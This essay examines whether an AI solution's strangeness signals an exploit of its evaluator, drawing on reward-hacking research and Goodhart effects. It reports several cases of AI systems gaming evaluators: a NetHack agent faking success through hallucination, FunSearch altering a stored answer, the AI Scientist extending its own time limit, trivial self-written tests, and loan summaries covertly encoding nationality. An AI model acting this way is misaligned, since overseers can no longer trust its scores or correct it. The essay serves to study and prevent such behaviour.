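# Whether the strangeness of an AI solution is evidence that it exploits its evaluator

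## What the question asks, and how evidence could answer it

Many AI systems work by search or trial and error. A designer chooses how to score attempts, and the system makes a very large number of them and keeps those that score best. Occasionally the winner is something that specialists find bizarre and cannot check directly. It may be a real advance that people had missed, or it may score well only because the scoring went wrong. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the bizarreness is itself a reason for suspicion. The answer matters most when nobody can tell by inspection which has happened.

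The two can be very hard to tell apart at first. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, retells one case of each. In both cases, the researchers got a result they had good reason to think was unattainable.

### The mold and the Oracle

NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon that changes with each new game. A version for AI research includes a task called Oracle, which is to find a character of that name. The game places her at random between the fifth and ninth levels. According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), reaching her means going down several staircases and often searching whole levels. No method had made meaningful progress on the task without demonstrations from human players.

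In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) built a new training signal from the judgments of the language model Llama 2. They gave it pairs of the short messages that NetHack prints during play, such as "The door opens", and asked which one looked more like good play. They used its answers to build a reward model, a network that assigns each message a number. Then they trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) on a weighted sum of that number and the task's own reward for finding the Oracle. *Motif* reports that the agent succeeded in about 30% of games, while Dharna and colleagues put the figure at 40%. Either figure is startling, because the other methods had made no progress on the task.

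When the researchers inspected the agent's play, they found that it almost never went past the first level. It stayed alive there, for thousands of turns if necessary, until a yellow mold appeared. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which in NetHack makes the character hallucinate, so that monsters look like other creatures. The agent then sought out a monster and left it alone instead of attacking it as it normally would. If the agent survived the encounter and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle. The success check tested only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, so it marked the task complete.

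An agent trained on the task's reward alone never found the trick, even though the success check had the same flaw. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the check so that success while hallucinating did not count, their method still solved the task, but less often. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2, keeping the meaning nearly the same, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle.

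### The tenth dimension

Two photons are entangled when measurements on them agree in ways that no separate description of each photon can reproduce. The "dimension" of the entanglement is roughly the number of alternatives involved. In an example from the physicist Mario Krenn, the photons in a three-dimensionally entangled pair are both red, both green or both blue, with all three possibilities present at once.

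*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn and co-authors, 2015) introduced Melvin, a program Krenn wrote to design experiments that produce complicated entangled states. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) describes how the search runs. The program places two crystals that emit photon pairs on a virtual optical table and adds components from a toolbox, such as beam splitters, holograms and prisms. It calculates the resulting quantum state and tests it against the search criteria, starting with the tests that take the least computation. It reports the setups that pass to the user and adds some of them to the toolbox as ready-made parts for later attempts.

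In March 2014 Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to emit pairs entangled in three dimensions. He reasoned that reshuffling two such pairs could yield at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, and took this as an absolute limit. A week later the program had reported a state with ten dimensions.

A bug in the simulator could have produced the same report. It took Krenn a few days, and much discussion with his doctoral adviser Anton Zeilinger, to find out that there was none. He had assumed that each crystal would emit one pair, but four photons can also come from a single crystal that fires twice. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) explains that the setup held three cases in superposition: the first crystal firing twice, the second firing twice, and each firing once. (Dharna and colleagues mention only the first two.) Because the photons' origin could vary,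 the multiplication that gave nine no longer set a limit. The setup overlapped the photons' paths so that nothing revealed which crystal they came from, a technique that dated back to an experiment Zou, Wang and Mandel reported in 1991. Krenn had not known of it, and nobody had used it to generate entanglement.

The physicists also reran the search with fewer and fewer components until the solutions were simple enough to reveal the principle, then generalised it by hand. Kysela, Erhard and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity*, built the simplest versions in the laboratory. They measured an average fidelity, or agreement with the intended state, of 87.5% across three different three-dimensional states. Their experiment did not produce the ten-dimensional state, so the case for that state rests on the calculation and the tested principle behind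 it.

### Evaluators, overseers and exploits

The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the score, whether that is a reward function, a test suite, a simulator, a learned model or a human judge. The *overseer* is the person or body that decides whether to accept a solution. The evaluator that mattered was the success check in the NetHack case and the simulator together with the search criteria in the quantum case. The researchers were the overseers in both.

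An *exploit* is a solution that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator or its environment, not because it does the intended task. A *genuine solution* scores well because it does the intended task well. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, is when an AI system finds and uses exploits. The standard example is the boat in the video game CoastRunners that ran up points without finishing the race. By these definitions, eating the mold was an exploit and the ten-dimensional state was a genuine solution.

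Klissarov and colleagues were right about how hard it is to reach the Oracle but wrong about what their success check measured. Krenn's simulator was sound, but he misjudged what two crystals can do. An overseer who sees a result that should be impossible can infer that some belief of theirs is false, but not whether that belief concerned the evaluator or the task.

The definitions depend on the word "intended", which is somewhat imprecise. Designers often spell out an intention only after something has violated it, as when the NetHack researchers added the condition that the agent be sober. Few people would dispute that dreaming of the Oracle doesn't count as finding her, but other cases will be less clear.

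### Four kinds of strangeness

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), an earlier collection of such stories, defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or theory, and treats it as part of the experimenter's "subjective experience". In Krenn's case, for example, a physicist who had the 1991 experiment fresh in mind might have been much less astonished. So a claim that a solution is strange is incomplete unless it specifies who finds it strange, what that person knew, and in what respect it is strange. The respect must be specified because the word "strange" covers at least four different things.

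A solution can be *improbable under a reference policy*, that is, under a model of what humans or an earlier trusted system would do. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, is the famous instance. This kind has a standard measure, surprisal, in bits:

$$s(x) = -\log_2 \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the reference policy gives to the solution $x$. A move with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and a move with probability 1/1024 carries ten. For a solution made of many steps the bits add up:

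$$s(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Long solutions have high surprisal even when every step is ordinary, just as any particular sequence of a hundred fair coin tosses has a surprisal of a hundred bits, however dull it looks. The informative measure is how far a solution's surprisal exceeds what is typical of the reference policy's own outputs of the same length.

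A solution can also be strange because *no human can find a reason for it*. Nobody could explain Krenn's state for a few days, which shows that this kind of strangeness can disappear with study. It also depends partly on how the search works. Krenn and colleagues argue that a search over discrete components tends to produce states with few terms and simple probabilities, so a person can often grasp the principle. Improbability and lack of a reason can each occur without the other. An expert may see at once why an unheard-of move works, and everyone may play a familiar move out of custom without being able to justify it.

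A solution can also have *a score far above expectation*, which an overseer can notice without looking at the solution. This is the feature the two cases most clearly share, since one involved success in 30% or 40% of games where rivals had failed, and the other involved ten dimensions where the calculation gave nine.

The last category is *a route outside the task*. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises programs, once found the stored correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. The AI Scientist, a system for automated machine-learning research, hit a two-hour limit on its experiments and edited its code to allow four hours instead of making the experiments faster. Dharna and colleagues report both cases. The mold case also belongs here because the task was to descend the dungeon and the agent stayed on the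 first level, although all its moves were legal in the game.

This fourth kind is so close to the definition of an exploit that one could make the claim true by definition, by calling a route "outside the task" whenever it turns out to be a cheat. The boundary is useful as evidence only if it is set before anyone knows how the case turned out. Even then, overseers can put it in the wrong place. Krenn said that the program had overcome a limit that he "imposed", but he had imposed only the components. He had inferred the limit of nine from them, and the winning design stayed within the rules.

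### Strangeness as evidence

Suppose an overseer has a high-scoring solution and does not know whether it is an exploit ($E$) or genuine ($G$). Then the overseer notices that it is strange ($S$). Bayes' rule gives $P(E \mid S) = P(S \mid E)\,P(E)/P(S)$, and the same with $G$ in place of $E$. Dividing the first by the second removes $P(S)$ and leaves the odds form:

$$\frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(G \mid S)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(S \mid G)}$$

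On the left are the posterior odds that the solution is an exploit. The first factor on the right is the *prior odds*, the odds before anyone considers the strangeness. The second is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more often exploits look strange than genuine solutions do. Above 1, strangeness counts against a solution. At exactly 1 it is irrelevant, and below 1 it counts in the solution's favour. All of these probabilities concern solutions that already score well, since nobody needs to decide about the others. (The rule as written also treats every solution as wholly one thing or the other, which is a simplification.)

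The dispute is about three quantities: $P(S \mid E)$, $P(S \mid G)$ and the prior odds that a high-scoring solution is an exploit. Somebody who thinks that anything far beyond human ability must look alien is claiming that $P(S \mid G)$ is high. Because no probability exceeds 1, the likelihood ratio $P(S \mid E)/P(S \mid G)$ cannot exceed $1/P(S \mid G)$, so if nearly all genuine superhuman solutions look strange, strangeness is at most weak evidence of an exploit. The ratio is also lower if most exploits look ordinary, since that makes $P(S \mid E)$ low. Two people who agree on the ratio can still reach very different conclusions about a strange solution if they disagree about how common exploits are among high-scoring solutions.

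A solution with 20 bits of surprisal is one that the reference policy would produce about once in a million tries. A surprisal this large shows that the solution is unlike human work. But the overseer is comparing two other explanations, that the system found a flaw in the evaluator or that it found something good, and either kind of system could easily produce solutions that a human never would. How strongly the surprisal supports either explanation depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often each one yields solutions this unlike human work.

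Each of the four kinds of strangeness has its own likelihood ratio, and there is no reason to expect the ratios to agree. An overseer who notices several kinds in one solution cannot simply multiply their ratios, because the kinds overlap. For example, a route outside the task will usually also be improbable under a model of human behaviour, so counting both in full would count much of the same evidence twice.

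Estimating $P(S \mid E)$ would require a set of known exploits gathered without regard to how strange they looked, and estimating $P(S \mid G)$ would require a similar set of confirmed advances. The collections of anecdotes don't meet this requirement because they were selected for surprise. Lehman and colleagues put out a call for surprising stories and chose 32 of the 90 submissions, and Dharna and colleagues also gathered surprises. Exploits that looked normal and improvements that were sound but unremarkable had little chance of being included. These collections can therefore prove that strange exploits and strange genuine solutions both exist, but they can't be used to estimate how often exploits or genuine solutions look strange.

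Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once one knows the outcome. Yellow mold and hallucination, for example, sound like an obvious loophole to anyone who has just read the explanation. The best record of how strange a solution seemed is therefore one that the overseer made before learning the explanation.

Estimating the prior odds requires a different count, of all high-scoring solutions from comparable systems and evaluators, and it is hard to decide which ones are comparable. In the NetHack experiments, rewording one prompt produced an agent that did the task instead of one that exploited the flawed success check, even though the game, the check and the training method stayed the same.

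## The case for counting strangeness against a solution

Designers check an evaluator on the solutions they have, mostly from people or earlier systems, and correct the mistakes they find. They can't check it on solutions nobody has seen, so it is likely to be least accurate on the strangest ones. A search keeps whatever scores highest, and a mistake in a candidate's favour raises its score just as real merit does. The winners should therefore include many solutions that won because of a mistake, and most of these should be unfamiliar. If so, the likelihood ratio for strangeness is above 1.

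The argument works even if the system does not intend to cheat. The designers of the NetHack success check had little reason to try it on a hallucinating character, and training reinforced whatever passed it.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, apply this reasoning to AlphaGo's Move 37. They argue that the move turned out to be very good because the rules of Go specify exactly what winning is. When the reward might be wrong, an incomprehensible strategy may score well only because the reward fails on unfamiliar behaviour. They add that overseers can't be relied on to notice that they are in this situation, let alone to tell whether the strategy is good or the reward has failed.

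### What a high score implies

A small model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each candidate's score $Y$ is its true value $V$ plus an error $\varepsilon$, and that value and error are independent, normal and centred on zero. An overseer sees only the score $y$. For normal variables centred on zero, the best estimate of $V$ is $y$ times the covariance of $V$ and $Y$, divided by the variance of $Y$. Because the error is independent of the value, that covariance is just $\text{var}(V)$, so

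$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid Y=y] = y \times \frac{\text{var}(V)}{\text{var}(V)+\text{var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If both variances are 1, a score of 5 implies an expected value of 2.5. If the error variance is 4 for unfamiliar solutions, the same score implies an expected value of 1, and the chance that the solution is worse than average rises from about 0.02% to about 13%.

The search makes this worse by filling the top of the list with unfamiliar candidates. Suppose that half the candidates are familiar and half unfamiliar, with the variances just given. An unfamiliar candidate will score above 5 about sixty times as often as a familiar one, purely because its score varies more. The search has no taste for strangeness, yet nearly everything it returns is strange. (That also weakens strangeness as a test, since most of the good solutions above 5 are unfamiliar too.)

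The formula supports discounting a strange solution's score, but not rejecting the solution outright. In the example, a strange solution that scores 12.5 has the same expected value as a familiar one that scores 5. The size of the discount depends on two variances that the overseer usually has to guess. The example also assumes that true value varies no more among strange solutions than among familiar ones, which opponents of the view deny.

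A similar effect occurs in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted on the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page, three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. With a thousand such options, the average overstatement would be about 3.2.

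The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of their figures for this case after finding an error in their simulation, but the pattern stayed the same. They recommend shrinking the estimates with Bayesian methods like the formula above, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism".

The optimizer's curse applies to any high score, however ordinary the solution looks. It is a reason to distrust strange solutions in particular only if the evaluator makes larger errors on them.

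### Two Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy, which divides the law into four effects. Two of these matter most here.

The formula describes *regressional* Goodhart. The score contains noise, so selecting for the score partly selects for noise. Gao and colleagues prove a version of the formula and point out that, under its assumptions, true value always rises with the score, so more optimisation is less useful than it looks but does no harm.

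*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes solutions outside the range where the score was a good guide. Their example is answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, but beyond some point selecting for length no longer improves quality. A higher score can then go with a lower true value. The case for suspicion relies mainly on this effect, because it is the one that links the evaluator's errors to unfamiliarity.

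(The other two effects are causal, where the score tracks something that merely accompanies quality, and adversarial, where the system actively manipulates the score.)

### Optimising against a model of human judgment

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how these effects develop in language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to raise the predicted score. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so the researchers replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs.

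They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases they tracked how far the optimised policy had moved from the initial one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

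The KL divergence of a policy from a reference policy measures how strange the policy's outputs are on average. It is the average, over those outputs, of their surprisal under the reference policy minus their surprisal under the policy itself. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The proxy's score kept climbing as optimisation went on, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two curves:

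$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. On the best-of-*n* curve, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone by $d = \alpha/\beta$. The researchers chose this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it held when they tested it at *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal Goodhart. The term shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models were more robust to optimisation.

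These results support the claim that a learned evaluator becomes misleading as solutions move away from what it has seen. They don't show that distance alone causes this. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n*, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues also note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without affecting either score. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. The experiment also differs from the real problem, because its "truth" was another neural network and it leaves out any mismatch between human labels and what people want.

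*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that learn from preference comparisons without training a separate reward model. The curve from the earlier reinforcement-learning work still fitted when GPT-4's judgments served as the gold standard, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy should move given how much data the reward model has seen. In their model, a policy within $K$ nats of the reference, using $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

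$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Moving further from the reference policy is therefore useful only up to about the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles that distance and raises the possible gain by only about 40%.

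Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons over that same range. The best achievable gold score followed the predicted square root of $\log M$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 for clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. (For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.)

This is close to a quantitative version of the suspicious view, since the amount of strangeness worth allowing depends on how much the evaluator has been checked. But that result follows partly from the theory's assumption that the merits of different responses are independent, which means a comparison between responses reveals nothing about any others. An evaluator that generalises well to new solutions could justify allowing more strangeness.

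### Charging for distance

RLHF already includes a charge for strangeness. Developers usually maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the initial policy. The policy that does this best gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{Y(x)/\lambda}$$

So $\lambda$ is the increase in score needed to offset each one-nat drop in a response's log-probability under the reference policy. A response that is a thousand times less likely than another under that policy needs a score $6.9\lambda$ higher to appear equally often.

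The benefit of this KL penalty is less clear than its popularity suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not measurably raise the gold score at any given KL distance. It acted like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Farquhar and colleagues object that KL distance isn't directly connected to how dangerous, hard to supervise or surprising a policy is. The right strength for the penalty is also hard to judge if the overseer can't detect exploits.

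Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more true value than the reference policy.

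The construction leaves the policy almost unchanged but makes it produce an extreme score slightly more often. Suppose the score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the reference policy, and the new policy scores above one million once in every 100,000 attempts. This raises the average score by more than 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with variance 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of 50 nats.

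Kwa and colleagues also consider an overseer who accepts anything above a threshold. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of what passes falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score almost certainly reflects an extreme error. The formula from the normal model, where expected value grows in proportion to the score, no longer holds.

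It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by more than 13 nats and reward by less than 0.03. They warn that future rewards could still have heavy tails, because many real quantities do, such as financial returns.

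Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, loosening the penalty on strangeness lets true value grow without limit, so the penalty only holds back good solutions. But Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline, and Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and value were dependent.

They give an example of how such dependence can do harm even with light tails. True value has a normal distribution with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when the value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so the score is unbiased at every level of value. Once the threshold is high, nearly everything that passes it has a value in that ordinary range, because a large error is much more common than a truly exceptional solution. (They give the limit of the expected value as 0, but it is actually 1, the top of the range. Either way it stops growing.)

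The heavy-tail theorem is a strong objection to the KL penalty but a weaker one to the suspicion of strange outputs that motivates it. The penalty is based on average strangeness, and the policy in the example is normal 99,999 times out of 100,000. The reference policy would almost never produce the remaining output, and an overseer who examined that output by itself would find it extremely strange.

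### Limits on rare solutions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (*Quantilizers*, 2016) limits individual outputs instead of the average. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as a model of what humans do. It ranks the actions by score, then samples from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution in proportion to the base probabilities, whereas an ordinary optimiser would take the highest-scoring action.

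A bound on harm follows directly. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$. For any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If people would find a harmful exploit by chance once in a million attempts, the quantilizer will use it at most once in 10,000. The bound holds for any distribution of the evaluator's errors, including heavy-tailed ones, and nobody needs to know how harmful each solution is.

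The same cap applies to genuine advances, so a solution that people would find once in a million attempts also appears at most once in 10,000. The bound weakens over long tasks, since an agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately raises the factor from $1/q$ to $(1/q)^{10}$. Farquhar and colleagues add that the right fraction and base distribution are difficult to choose.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a penalty from how well the evaluator works on familiar behaviour. It defines a proxy as a reward that has some correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy achieved. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people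 do.

They measure strangeness by a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. This captures where the actions lead, whereas the usual KL penalty in RLHF compares only the choices made in each situation. And they replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}-1\right)^2\right]$$

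where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy.

The reason for this choice is another split into value and error. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy $\tilde Z$ then equals $rZ + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$, where $Z$ is the true reward and $W$ is an error uncorrelated with it. A new policy can inflate the average of $W$ only by behaving differently from the base policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the inflation to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So

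$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Maximising the bracket maximises a guaranteed improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a follow-up, gives the penalty's strength in the original units as the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a perfect proxy needs no penalty. On this account, strangeness should count more against a solution when the evaluator is less reliable on familiar solutions. But someone has to estimate $r$ without fully observing the true reward.

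Chi-squared also penalizes rare extremes far more than KL does. If the base policy reaches a situation once in a million steps and the new policy reaches it once in a hundred, that situation adds about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence and 100 to the chi-squared divergence. In the construction by Kwa and colleagues, the chi-squared divergence grows without limit as KL shrinks to zero, if the scores have finite variance.

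Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF. They report that penalties on occupancy measures gave better true reward in all the environments. In some environments, penalties on action choices were hard to tune and either failed to stop the hacking or prevented any real improvement. Results with chi-squared also depended less on the strength of the penalty than results with KL.

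### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues go further and try to remove the incentive to learn strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn a plan whose early steps make sense only once the result is known. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an approval score. The overseer sets this score by predicting how useful the action will be, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer can predict will be useful.

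MONA is meant to prevent exploits that need several steps, such as disabling a check and then taking advantage of its absence. The researchers compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments designed to encourage such exploits.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on code that returned a constant. The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on separate high-quality tests. The results held over ten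 runs of each method.

In another environment, the model summarised a loan application, with a penalty for any mention of the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher than this and almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to describe the finances of English applicants more gloomily than those of Welsh applicants. Changing only the nationality in an application greatly reduced its score. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

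The last environment was a simple grid world in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can collect extra reward by first blocking the camera with a box. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, but the one-step MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizons still gave good performance without the exploit. MONA also unlearned the exploit when they started it from a policy that always blocked the camera.

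MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to sway that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the exploit returned. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers.

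Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition". They say that Move 37 would be difficult or even impossible to reach with it, because the foresight behind the move surprised people. They prove that if approval equals the long-run value an expert would achieve after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can still do better, because judging a step is often easier than thinking of it. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, whose risks they considered limited.

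The experiments measure the benefit of this restriction much better than its drawbacks. In all three environments, the strategies lost under MONA were exploits. None of the environments had an excellent plan that the overseer couldn't foresee, so the experiments can't show how many solutions like Move 37 the restriction would rule out.

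## The case against penalising strangeness

Opponents of these penalties care most about excellent plans that no overseer could foresee, which MONA's test environments lacked. Specialists have usually studied the familiar solutions for years, so a large improvement is more likely to lie somewhere they haven't looked. On this view, solutions that exceed human knowledge will look unfamiliar, and penalising unfamiliarity removes the gains people built the system to achieve.

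### Judging an action before its results

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an agent's action without waiting to see its results. If the expert underrates a strategy that works, training discourages it and the agent never learns it. They say that relying on such scores usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

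Their alternative is a grounded reward, a signal that comes from the consequences of an action. An expert who scores a cake recipe from reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted supplies a grounded reward. Exam results could be the grounded reward for a tutoring system, and carbon dioxide measurements could be the reward for a system meant to reduce global warming.

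They also argue from the history of science. An agent trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. A reference policy built from the opinions of 300 years ago would have given quantum mechanics a tiny probability, so a penalty based on that policy would have been large.

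MONA's approval score is prejudgement in this sense. But a rater can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had, so agents trained on human judgments are less limited than Silver and Sutton sometimes imply when they write that such agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This training excludes strategies whose value the rater can't recognise even when shown them.

### Small discoveries and missing concepts

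In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver describes self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, as a long series of "micro discoveries". The program tries something slightly new, keeps it if it works, and builds on it. After millions of these steps, its play can be very different from anything people do.

A program's play can quickly move far from human play. Suppose people would choose a certain move once in a million times. If each round of training doubles that probability for the program, it will play the move more often than not after nineteen rounds. A penalty for distance from human play counts all nineteen doublings, even though no single one looks alarming, and however well the program tested each one.

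AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. Silver recalls that over 40 days of training it rediscovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. An overseer who saw only the finished program couldn't have known that it had found the human sequences before departing from them.

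In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023) draws two overlapping circles, M for what machines know and H for what humans know. She places Move 37 in "M minus H", the region that only machines know. She also expects that region to produce harmful behaviour that nobody is prepared for. Her diagram therefore explains why a real advance would look strange, but it gives no reason to think that a strange solution is more likely to be an advance than a harmful surprise.

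Kim's remedy is to enlarge H. She and her colleagues showed grandmasters the moves that the chess program AlphaZero would play in selected positions, then tested them on new positions. All of them improved, though there were some concepts that none of them learned. Kim thinks people may be unable to grasp some machine knowledge, so teaching can reduce the overseer's problem but probably can't remove it.

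### When true value varies too

The numerical case for suspicion gave unfamiliar solutions a larger error variance, 4 instead of 1, but kept the variance of their true value at 1. Opponents can reject the second assumption. Unexplored territory may hold much better solutions than familiar ground, as well as much worse ones. If the variance of true value also rises to 4, the discount factor is

$$\frac{4}{4+4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

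which is the same as for familiar solutions. A score of 5 then implies an expected value of 2.5 whether or not the solution is strange, and the extra suspicion disappears. If the variance of true value rose to 9, the factor would be 9/13 and the same score would imply about 3.5, so strangeness would count in the solution's favour. In this model, strangeness lowers the estimate only if it multiplies the error variance by more than it multiplies the variance of true value.

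The same assumption makes a penalty more harmful. With a variance of 4, a true value above 5 is more than 20,000 times as common among unfamiliar solutions as among familiar ones. A search confined to familiar solutions would almost never find a value that high.

Some reasons for caution remain even with equal variances. The estimate for the strange solution is less certain, and its true value has about a 4% chance of being below zero, compared with 0.02% for the familiar one. That matters to an overseer who would lose more from a bad solution than gain from an equally good one.

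The example also assumes that unfamiliar solutions are as good on average as familiar ones, which is doubtful. Most moves that no Go player would consider are bad. If the average true value of unfamiliar solutions is −3, with both variances still at 4, a score of 5 implies an expected value of only 1, the same figure the suspicious side reached by assuming that only the errors vary more. The reply shows that larger errors alone don't justify extra suspicion, but it gives no evidence that true value varies more by the same factor.

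### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

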